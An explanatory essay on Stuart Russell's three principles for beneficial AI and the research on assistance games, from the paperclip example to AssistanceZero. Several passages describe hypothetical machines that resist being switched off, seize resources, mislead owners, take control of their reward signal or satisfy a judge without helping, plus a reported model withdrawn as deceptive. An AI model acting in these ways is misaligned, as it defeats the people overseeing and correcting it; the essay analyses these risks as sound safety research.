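# Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines and what they leave out

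## What the three principles say and what problem they answer

Stuart Russell's three principles are a proposal for building artificial intelligence that stays useful to people, and under their control, however capable it becomes. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, a co-founder of its Center for Human-Compatible AI, and co-author with Peter Norvig of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He set them out for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only goal should be to bring about what people prefer, it should start out not knowing what they prefer, and it should learn this from what they do.

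Researchers have turned Russell's principles into mathematical models and proved results about how machines behave in them. The proposal also raises philosophical questions because it relies so heavily on the idea of "what people prefer". People disagree with one another, they change, and some wish others harm. Some things that matter may not be part of anyone's preferences. Both the technical and philosophical work start from Russell's diagnosis of what is wrong with the usual way of building AI.

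### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI systems the standard model. People choose an objective, put it into a machine that is good at optimizing, and let the machine run. A route planner gets a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, and searches for the route with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system gets a numerical reward at each step and learns by trial and error which course of action collects the most reward over time. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that neighboring fields work the same way: control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize losses, and economists maximize utility or welfare.

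The standard model rests on a definition of intelligence that AI took from philosophy and economics. A person is intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and by analogy, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its own objectives. Russell thinks the analogy was the mistake. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that machines, unlike people, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives. He wants machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, and the standard model delivers this only if people copy their objectives into the machine without error.

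Russell thinks people can't fully specify what they want once a machine acts in the open world. He usually illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food, his drink and his family. The wish was clear but incomplete, because Midas also wanted to eat and had mentioned only the gold.

An incomplete objective need not be a disaster if people can correct it. Russell says that when machines were stupid and could do little, someone who had put in the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off, fix it and try again. That remedy is not available with a capable machine. In Ovid's version of the myth, the god lets Midas undo his wish by washing in a river. If a very capable machine had the wish as its fixed objective, it would rank futures with more gold above futures with less. Because it would make no gold once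 Midas switched it off, it would prefer plans in which he cannot reach the switch. For the same reason, it would favor acquiring resources, and it could favor misleading Midas about what it is going to do until he can no longer interfere.

None of this requires malice, consciousness or an instinct for survival. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the underlying observation that a machine has to keep existing to achieve nearly anything, so almost any goal gives it a reason to preserve itself, even if nobody programs it to.

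But the argument applies only to machines that plan well, over long stretches, for a fixed objective, and it doesn't establish how closely any given AI system fits that description. Russell also accepts the standard model where people can state the objective completely, as in chess, and treats it as a special case of his own model.

### The principles, word by word

In Russell's replacement, the machine still optimizes, but its objective is different. The first principle is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

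*Preferences* is the word most open to misreading. Russell intends it to cover everything a person cares about, arbitrarily far into the future, and not only small choices such as tea over coffee. Suppose Harriet, the human in the examples of *Human Compatible* (the robot is Robbie), could watch two films, each showing a life she might lead, in enough detail that watching was like living it. She could say which life she preferred, or that she was indifferent. Her preferences in Russell's sense are whatever lies behind such answers. His 2022 essay has a more technical version, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a gamble with known odds. This version is wider, because the films, taken literally, show only lives that Harriet would lead, while a complete future includes events she will never witness, such as what happens to her town after her death. Russell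 needs the wider version if preferences are to cover everything she might care about.

Russell deliberately limits the principles to human preferences. He thinks a beneficiary has to be specified, and he chooses people rather than, say, cockroaches. Animals count to the extent that people care about them. The preferences are those of actual individuals, not one ideal set that machines should work out and adopt.

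The word *only* in the first principle makes the machine purely altruistic. Robbie does not value its existence for its own sake. It may still get out of the way of a truck, because a wrecked robot is no use to Harriet and she would have to pay for the repairs. This is why Russell, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, called the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tells robots to protect themselves, unnecessary. The first principle already gives a robot every reason to protect itself that its owners could want, and an extra rule would only add a motive that might conflict with human interests.

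Russell calls the *initially uncertain* part the key to the whole approach. A machine that takes its objective as known has no reason to ask whether a plan is all right, and it treats people screaming at it to stop as mere noise. If the machine is unsure what people want, the screaming gives it information about their preferences. Russell concludes that an uncertain machine would be willing to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. The word "initially" allows the uncertainty to shrink, though he adds in his earlier essay that it may never disappear.

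Russell uses *behavior* broadly, and his 2022 list includes inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts and social structures. Speech counts, and so does putting a vase in the middle of a table. A visitor from another planet, walking through empty houses, could infer from where the vases stand that the owners would rather not have them broken. The word *ultimate* allows for indirect evidence such as novels and court records, which are also products of human behavior. Learning from behavior is different from imitating it. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university. A machine that watches him should conclude that he badly wants his children to have an education and look for ways to help that harm nobody, rather than learn to take bribes.

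The third principle also has a more philosophical purpose. Harriet's preferences are outside the machine, which cannot observe them directly, so Russell connects the two through her choices. He argues that if a preference made no difference to any choice Harriet makes or would make, it would probably be meaningless to say that she has it.

Russell's three principles are a guide for researchers and developers. He says explicitly that he does not mean them as laws for AI systems to follow, and a programmer could not write them directly into code. The best-known mathematical version of the principles is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine work toward the same payoff, but only the human knows what that payoff is.

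### Utility, expected utility and updating

Any such model needs a way to represent how much someone prefers one thing to another and a way to choose actions when outcomes are uncertain. The tools for both are older than AI. A *utility* is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is to someone. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

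Suppose Robbie has to order either a very spicy curry or a bowl of soup for Harriet's dinner while she is out. Robbie doesn't know whether Harriet loves spicy food or can't stand it, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The curry has a utility of 10 for Harriet if she loves spicy food and −10 if she can't stand it. The soup has a utility of 4 either way.

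- Curry: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0
- Soup: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4

On this information Robbie should order the soup. Then it opens the fridge and sees a half-empty bottle of chili sauce. Say that 80 percent of people who love hot food keep such a bottle, and 20 percent of people who can't stand it do too, perhaps for their guests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a new probability that Harriet loves hot food:

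(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

This is the *posterior*. The curry now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 and the soup still has 4, so Robbie should order the curry.

Robbie could also call Harriet first. If she says she loves hot food, Robbie orders the curry, for a utility of 10; if not, it orders the soup, for 4. Before the call, the expected utility of this plan is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. That is 2.8 more than ordering the curry straight away, so the call is worth making unless the interruption lowers Harriet's utility by more than that. A machine that was certain of her taste from the start would calculate the call's value as zero.

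The example depends on Robbie being able to get more evidence about Harriet's taste. Without it, Robbie might as well average the two possibilities once and treat the result as a fixed objective. Russell grants this, and writes that the difference between his model and the standard one is the flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are running.

### "Whose values are you going to put in?"

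Russell does not propose putting anyone's values into machines, though he reports in *Human Compatible* that this is the most common misunderstanding of his proposal. He warns against doing so because values are so hard to get right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. Machines should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete. That could mean billions of separate models, one for every person on Earth. Russell did not think this too much to ask of future systems, since Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles.

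Russell blames part of the confusion on the word "value". In ordinary usage, values are what people draw on to settle moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly utility, and applies to anything "from pizza to paradise". He means the technical sense. He also does not think the main danger lies in moral dilemmas, because a machine could resolve most of them wrongly without catastrophe, and whether the human race should survive is not a dilemma.

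The objection came up again a few years later in the magazine *Noema*, whose editor, Nathan Gardels, had written that no one conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples. Gardels printed Russell's reply in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell wrote that he knew of no one in the field who believed there was a single universal set of human values to put into the machine. He argued that even a simple machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would accommodate differences between groups, since the value of an action affecting only one group would depend only on that group's preferences. When groups conflict, he added, there must be trade-offs, whoever makes the decision.

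This answers the charge that Russell wants to install his own tastes, but "nobody's" is a little too strong. The designers still decide that humans are the beneficiaries, that preferences matter rather than, for instance, happiness or virtue, and which rule the machine uses to combine them. Russell's provisional rule in the book is to treat everyone equally. In the *Noema* exchange he also said that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. Most people would agree, but that limits how much a preference may weigh, and Robbie's model of the believer would not contain that limit.

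### A pointer and not a list

Russell writes that machines should respond to human values and needs "whatever they are", so his first principle doesn't give the machine a list of good things. It works like telling a clerk to pay a prize to whoever wins the race, instead of to Anna. That instruction identifies the recipient by a fact about the world, so it remains correct if Anna comes in last. In the dinner example, Robbie's choice changed from soup to curry only because its estimate of Harriet's taste changed, while its objective stayed the same.

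This matters for the most familiar complaint about powerful optimizers, the omission objection, which is that such a machine will sacrifice anything of value that its objective leaves out. The objection is very strong when the objective is a list of human goods. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero, so the machine will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something on the list. Midas's wish, for example, gave his food a weight of zero. A critic needs to find only one missing item, and any list of human goods will always leave something out.

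Naming an omitted value doesn't refute an objective that points to whatever people prefer, as it would a fixed list of values. Suppose the critic says that Robbie will throw out a box of old letters because nobody told it that letters matter. If Harriet cares about the letters, the first principle already covers them. To press the objection, the critic has to show either that something is valuable even though no human being prefers it, or that people care about something the machine's estimate misses and keeps missing as evidence comes in. The second objection concerns how the machine learns rather than its objective, but it may be no less serious in practice. If Robbie starts with a probability of almost zero that anyone could care about old paper, it will throw the letters out, just as it would if it followed a list that didn't mention them.

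Russell's link between preference and choice limits what his principles can leave out, but some omissions remain possible. He counts a preference as real if it would affect some actual *or hypothetical* choice. Robbie, however, sees only what Harriet actually does. She may have a firm view about what should happen to the town's old cemetery in three hundred years, and she would act on it if asked, but it may leave no trace in anything she says, buys or builds. Her preference would then be part of the objective Robbie is supposed to pursue, but Robbie would have no evidence of it.

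A pointer to Harriet's preferences can also include too much, because it covers any spite she has as well as her love of the letters. *Human Compatible* concedes that machines may need to treat people differently if those people actively prefer the suffering of others.

### From "values" to "preferences", and Russell in 2026

The principles took a few years to reach their final wording. Russell (2017) showed the first one on slides in January of that year, with "robot" in place of "machine", and in April he presented the idea to a wide audience in the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, from about the same time, has all three in terms of "human values". The book changed this to "preferences", which Russell thought carried fewer preconceptions about morality. The third principle changed more. In the essay it is a modest statement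 that machines *can* learn about human values by observing people's choices. In the book, behavior is the ultimate source of information, a much stronger claim that leaves the machine with no other source if behavior is misleading.

Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, just after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The fullest public account of the interview is in Ukrainian, in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (roughly, "Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible", 2026). According to that account, Russell said that people imagine only one solution, building machines that are perfectly aligned with humans and know exactly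 what humans want, and that he considers this unattainable. He also objected to treating alignment as a one-time job after which people can leave the system to run by itself. He said he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it. The Ukrainian text renders the term as "alignment of goals", but his own earlier writing uses "value alignment".

Most of this was already in the second principle, although the headline sounds like a retreat from the book. A machine that is never quite sure what people want is by definition not perfectly aligned with them, and Russell proposed making that condition safe. "Value alignment" suggests instead that engineers match the machine's values to ours and are then finished, so his regret about the term is consistent with what he wrote in 2019.

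His remedies have changed more. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggested that machines could be built that would pose no threat however intelligent they became. He expected economic incentives to push companies toward such machines, but warned that competition could lead companies to cut corners. In 2026 he called for mandatory state certification of AI models before they reach the market, as with passenger aircraft, and criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow development. The book had predicted that capable machines with a wrong objective would engage in deception, among other behaviors. The scrapped model's test results fit that prediction, but they don't establish that the model deceived anyone for the reason Russell gave.

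He has never presented the principles as complete. Slides by Russell (2019) from some months before the book came out have one page headed "One robot, many humans" and another on "Real(ish) humans", who are irrational, inconsistent, sometimes nasty, and changeable. Put together with the lists in his later essays, the open questions are these:

- how a machine can infer preferences from people whose actions don't reliably reflect them;
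- how it should weigh one person's preferences against another's, and whether their strengths are comparable at all;
- what to do about evil preferences, and about preferences for having more than others have;
- whether to serve the Harriet of today or the Harriet of ten years from now;
- how to keep a machine from molding her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy;
- how to take account of the possibly vast number of people not yet born;
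- whether animals should count in their own right;
- how to stop anyone from building the other kind of machine.

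## How a machine can pursue an objective it does not know

Most later work uses the definition of an assistance game from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behavior to infer the reward it is pursuing. If a robot watched Harriet every morning, inferred her reward and adopted it as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of helping her get it. The first principle avoids this by making the robot's objective to maximize the reward Harriet receives.

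The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes Harriet acts as she would if she were alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is not a good teacher. Robbie would learn more if Harriet explained the steps and showed where she keeps the spare coffee. It would also help for Robbie to ask what the button with the steam symbol is for and to try making a cup or two while she watches, even if the coffee is undrinkable.

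### The definition

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ of actions for the robot;
- transition probabilities T, which give the chance of each next state, given the current state and what both players do;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, one of which, θ, describes what the human actually wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which gives the payoff at each step and depends on θ;
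- a prior P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Harriet sees both, but Robbie sees only the state. At every step they both observe the state, act, and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward. A policy is a rule for how a player acts after any history of play, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the first step.

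The shared reward corresponds to Russell's first principle, the hidden θ to the second, and Robbie's observation of Harriet's actions to the third. The definition doesn't require Harriet to teach or Robbie to learn. They do so when it increases the shared reward, which it often does because Robbie can help more when he knows more about θ. In an earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, the helper also didn't know the goal, but the model treated the human as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach.

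Robbie's policy can depend on states and actions but not on past rewards, because Robbie never sees the rewards. Russell explains in *Human Compatible* why this matters. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever pressed it until they collapsed. A capable machine that worked for a reward signal from people would have a similar reason to take control of them. In an assistance game, Harriet's smile is evidence about the payoff, not the payoff itself. Robbie would gain nothing by forcing her to smile and would lose a source of information.

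### Planning over beliefs

Games in which two cooperating players hold different information are extremely hard to solve in general. The known general methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only information the players don't share.

Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives Robbie an action and gives Harriet a sheet of instructions with one action for every possible θ. Harriet looks up her own θ and takes the action listed for it. This turns the two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information, called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible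 θs.

Robbie can therefore play optimally while tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ. In the dinner example, Robbie needed to remember the 0.8 probability that Harriet loves hot food, but not the bottle of chili sauce that led to it.

The reduced problem is still hard. If Harriet has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 instruction sheets to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by changing how the value of a situation is computed from the values of the situations that can follow it. The change relies on the human in the game having full information. The method still finds the optimal solution, and it also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games it made solvable,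 the human acted to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

The coordinator is a mathematical device, and no real Harriet will follow its instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal pair of policies is the best two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before Harriet learned θ. They call programming both players to do that "clearly infeasible in reality."

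### Paperclips and staples

A game from the 2016 paper, which Russell also uses in *Human Compatible*, is small enough to solve by hand and shows what the optimal policies look like. Harriet needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Robbie's prior over θ is uniform, so every value is equally likely. Each player moves once. Harriet goes first and can make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. Robbie sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

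Robbie gets no more evidence about θ, so it can act as if θ were equal to its current average estimate, m. Ninety paperclips are worth 90m, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), and fifty of each are worth 50m + 50(1 − m), which is 50 whatever m is. Robbie should therefore make only paperclips if m is above 5/9, only staples if m is below 4/9, and fifty of each in between.

If Harriet were alone, she would choose among two paperclips, worth 2θ to her, one of each, worth 1, and two staples, worth 2(1 − θ). She would make two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5 and two staples whenever it is below. One of each would never be better than both alternatives, and at exactly 0.5 she would be indifferent among all three.

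With Robbie watching, suppose that Harriet makes two paperclips if θ is above some threshold t, two staples if θ is below 1 − t, and one of each otherwise. On seeing two paperclips, Robbie knows that θ lies between t and 1. The average of that range is at least 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. On seeing one of each, Robbie knows that θ lies in a band centered on 0.5, and it makes 50 of each. Harriet can foresee this. Two paperclips will bring her 2θ + 90θ = 92θ in total, and one of each will bring her 1 + 50 = 51. She is indifferent when

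92θ = 51, so t = 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

By the same reasoning, two staples are best when θ is below 41/92, about 0.446. Neither player can now do better by changing policy alone.

Take a Harriet who slightly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.52:

| Harriet makes | Value of her items | Robbie makes | Value of Robbie's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
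| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 staples | 0.96 | 90 staples | 43.20 | 44.16 |

Alone, Harriet would make two paperclips. With Robbie there, she gives up 0.04 by making one of each, and Robbie's better-informed choice brings her 3.20 more. Her choice signals something like "I don't much mind which", and Robbie can interpret it that way only because a Harriet with strong tastes would have chosen differently. In Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), the example has θ = 0.49, and making one of each yields $51.00, compared with $46.92 for two staples.

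Averaged over the uniform prior, Harriet would get 51.5 if Robbie had to act without seeing her move. She would get 69 if she acted as though alone and Robbie drew the obvious conclusion, about 69.27 if both followed the optimal policies, and about 69.28 if Robbie knew θ from the start. In this game, nearly all the benefit comes from watching Harriet's ordinary behavior. Her deliberate teaching adds little on average, though it helps a good deal when θ is near the middle of its range.

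The solution also depends on a shared convention, which a shared objective doesn't guarantee. Suppose Harriet and Robbie had settled on the reverse code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips." Harriet's own move would produce slightly less value, but as long as Robbie read the code correctly, she would have no reason to abandon it. If only Harriet used it, with θ = 0.9, she would make two staples, Robbie would make ninety more, and the total value would be 9.2, compared with 82.8 under the ordinary code.

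Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid on which some squares were worth more than others, and then the robot acted alone from a random starting square. An "expert" human went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching human visited the other valuable areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching than after the expert's demonstration. It also learned best when it assumed the human was somewhat unreliable. It learned nothing if it assumed the human moved at random, and if it assumed the human was perfect, it couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same path.

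### Why a solved game should help Harriet

Russell relies on several results about assistance games, including one about switching the robot off. Another is that a robot that solves the game has non-negative value to the human, under certain assumptions about its prior's support (the range of preferences to which it gives nonzero probability) and bias (whether it gives those preferences the wrong probabilities).

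The result holds because Robbie can always do nothing, so the plan with the highest expected value must be at least as good in expectation as doing nothing. But this is an average over the prior, and an individual Harriet can still end up worse off. Suppose Robbie is considering cutting back some roses while their owner is away and out of reach. It believes 90 percent of owners would gain 1 from this and 10 percent would lose 5. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so Robbie cuts them back, and if it is right about the percentages, one owner in ten loses 5. If 30 percent of owners would actually lose 5, the true expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, and owners would on average be better off without Robbie.

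Leaving a possibility out of the machine's prior entirely can do more damage, because no amount of evidence will add it later. In *Human Compatible*, Harriet cares about the climate, and her robot, Robbie, starts with a long list of things that might concern her, from sea level to hurricanes, but not the color of the sky. If Robbie can do slightly better on the listed items by turning the sky orange, it will. Russell proposes that the machine never rule out a feature of the world in advance. When Harriet's choices make no sense in terms of the features Robbie knows, it should suspect that there is another and look for it. Russell knew of no working robot of this kind when he wrote the book.

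Robbie also needs a way to be careful about things whose value it doesn't know. Suppose Harriet asks for coffee. On one reading, she has told Robbie that she prefers coffee to no coffee, *all other things being equal*. Robbie can then act safely without knowing anything else about her, as long as it changes nothing else. Taken strictly, this permits very little, since even spending her money changes something else. But Robbie can also infer from the request that Harriet expects to find coffee nearby at an ordinary price, since she would hardly have asked if she thought the nearest coffee was two hundred miles away. If a cup costs twenty-two dollars, Robbie should come back and tell her.

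Uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine leave things as they are. If Robbie thought Harriet was equally likely to be pleased or annoyed to have the papers on her desk rearranged, and just as strongly either way, rearranging them would have an expected value of zero, and Robbie would have no reason to hold back. Robbie also needs the inference about the vases, which Russell's slides apply to the world in general. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a change is more likely to annoy Harriet than to please her. Russell cites Rohin Shah and colleagues' *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) for the conclusion that a robot will generally help in a "minimally invasive" way. He adds that a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences will still take actions that give people more options.

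This argument holds only to the extent that people control the thing in question. A tidy desk is evidence of what its owner wants because the owner can arrange it. People may be unable to stop a cellar from flooding every spring, so the flooding isn't evidence that they like it. A polluted river may reflect the preferences of the owners of the factory upstream more than those of the people who drink from it. In his slides, Russell writes that leaving things alone is "(usually)" good, and the qualifier is important.

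The same approach can improve much simpler systems. Engineers typically train an image classifier as if all mistakes were equally bad, although labeling a photograph of a person as a gorilla is far worse than confusing two kinds of terrier. Russell proposes giving the classifier a range of hypotheses about how bad each mistake would be. It could then label an image when no plausible mistake would be serious, answer "don't know" otherwise, and ask people how serious different mistakes are.

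### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only very small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals in a small two-dimensional grid. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), with Russell again a co-author, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The person has a particular house to build, and the assistant doesn't know which one. Both get +1 for each block placed or removed that brings the building closer to the goal, and −1 for each that takes it further away. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant can't list them and update the probability of each.

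The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO easily built houses when it knew the goal. When the goal was hidden, a simulated human needed about 200 actions with or without the assistant. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build little or nothing. After further tuning, the best version built 7 percent of the house.

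One of those adjustments rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a reward, which removes this motive.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. A building assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks are right, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network to predict both. For every position in the space, the network estimates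 the probability of each type of block being there in the finished house. The search then uses these probabilities to weigh each possible move, as Robbie weighed the curry against the soup. With the same simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house, and the number of actions the human took fell from 200 to 158.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated human that behaved like a real one. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several kinds of model. Models that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual moves well, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. The best compromise combined imitation with planning. This matters in practice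 for the third principle, because a machine that assumes people behave ideally misreads what they do.

In the final test, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned quickly from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person knocked out a block or two, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

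This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully on a goal it has to infer, even when there are an enormous number of possible goals, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual ways of training AI assistants. The imitator learned how to help from only about nine recorded sessions, after initial training on 10,000 simulated ones, whereas AssistanceZero could practice helping a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate or choose, because the usual RLHF method doesn't fit a game with a second player.

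The designers also had a good prior, which they wouldn't have outside a game. They drew the goals from a collection of houses that people had built, and tested the assistant on other houses from the same collection. No similar collection of complete human preferences exists. The participants also knew exactly what they wanted, because they had an assigned house to build.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a language model in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden goals would come from a large set of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that had to help over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask what the user meant. If the judge ran tests that the user couldn't see, the assistant would also have a reason to fix bugs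 that the user hadn't noticed. But the training itself would follow the standard model, with the judge's verdict as the fixed objective, and an assistant could learn to satisfy the judge without helping the user.

### Guarantees and shortcuts

AssistanceZero works in practice, but no theorem guarantees how close it comes to the best possible play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, proved such guarantees for a simpler game that repeats many times in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In each round the human sees her current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward.

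Even this game has a huge number of possible solutions. If each player has three actions, as in the paperclip game, and θ has ten possible values, there are about 1.6 million pairs of policies. With a hundred values, the number has 50 digits. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a mathematical structure that lets an algorithm avoid searching through them all. Over many rounds, their method earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks toward zero. They also proved that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, though particular games may be much easier.

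To reduce the shortfall, the two players have to develop a shared code without agreeing on one in advance. They can do this if the human changes her policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. Playing 10,000 times as many rounds then cuts the shortfall per round roughly tenfold, or about a hundredfold if the players start with a shared way of translating sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant.

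These guarantees need more than Harriet is likely to provide. She has to follow an algorithm too, recomputing a good joint policy from her past preferences and playing her part in it. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which Robbie in the original game never does, so something has to measure how well Harriet's preferences were met. Her preferences may vary from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if later preferences may depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the machine influenced what people want.

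Another way around the difficulty is to look for games in which the human can make her objective clear immediately. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) begins with a case where ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small structure, and the person has one of two shapes in mind. Shape A needs its next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

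Say that the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the person wants A, and that she does. She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if alone, so someone who wanted A would certainly make this move and someone who wanted B would make it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would also have finished B. Whenever the starting probability of A is below one third, nothing she can do will get her A. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because both kinds of person already behave perfectly rationally. The robot isn't *corrigible* here, meaning that she can't correct it.

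The robot can solve this problem with the same reasoning as in the paperclip game. Someone who wanted B and considered how the robot would interpret her move would put her block on top, because that rules out A. So if she puts it at the side, she must want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot work out in stages how a person would act alone, how a simple robot would interpret her actions, how she would act if she expected that interpretation, and how to interpret her actions given that expectation. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action. Their algorithm then solves the whole game without a long search over beliefs.

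But people don't always mean their actions as messages. Suppose that 30 percent of people want A and the rest want B, as the robot believes, but nobody considers the robot when placing a block. The people who want B will put their block at the side half the time, and the cleverer robot will then build A for them. It will be wrong in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent of cases, while the simple robot, which always builds B, will be wrong in 30 percent. If people do choose their moves as signals, the cleverer robot makes no mistakes and the simple one is still wrong in 30 percent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this objection that their robot at least responds to what people do, so a person who understands it can always get what she wants. That seems right for someone who works with the same robot every day, but less convincing for someone meeting one for the first time.

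Harriet may also find it hard to judge what the machine offers her. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026), an assistant suggests changes and the user accepts or rejects them. A user might reject a sweeping revision of a computer program because it is bad, or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu and colleagues show that a user will probably reject the suggestion that reveals most about how much that user can check. Planning for this helped in simulations where checking was the main obstacle, but they didn't test it with people.

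### From small games to powerful machines

In all these tests, mistakes do little harm. A misplaced block in Minecraft loses a point and someone can remove it on the next move, so an assistant does well if its guesses are right on average. The machines that worry Russell could take irreversible actions, whose expected value depends heavily on unlikely outcomes. If Robbie assigns a probability of 0.001 to an action causing a catastrophe a million times worse than its ordinary benefit, it shouldn't act. If its estimate is a billion times too low, its calculation will favor acting. Success at building houses is almost no evidence that a machine estimates such small probabilities accurately. Each experiment also involves only one human, although the 2016 paper already mentions groups of people with competing objectives as a possible extension.

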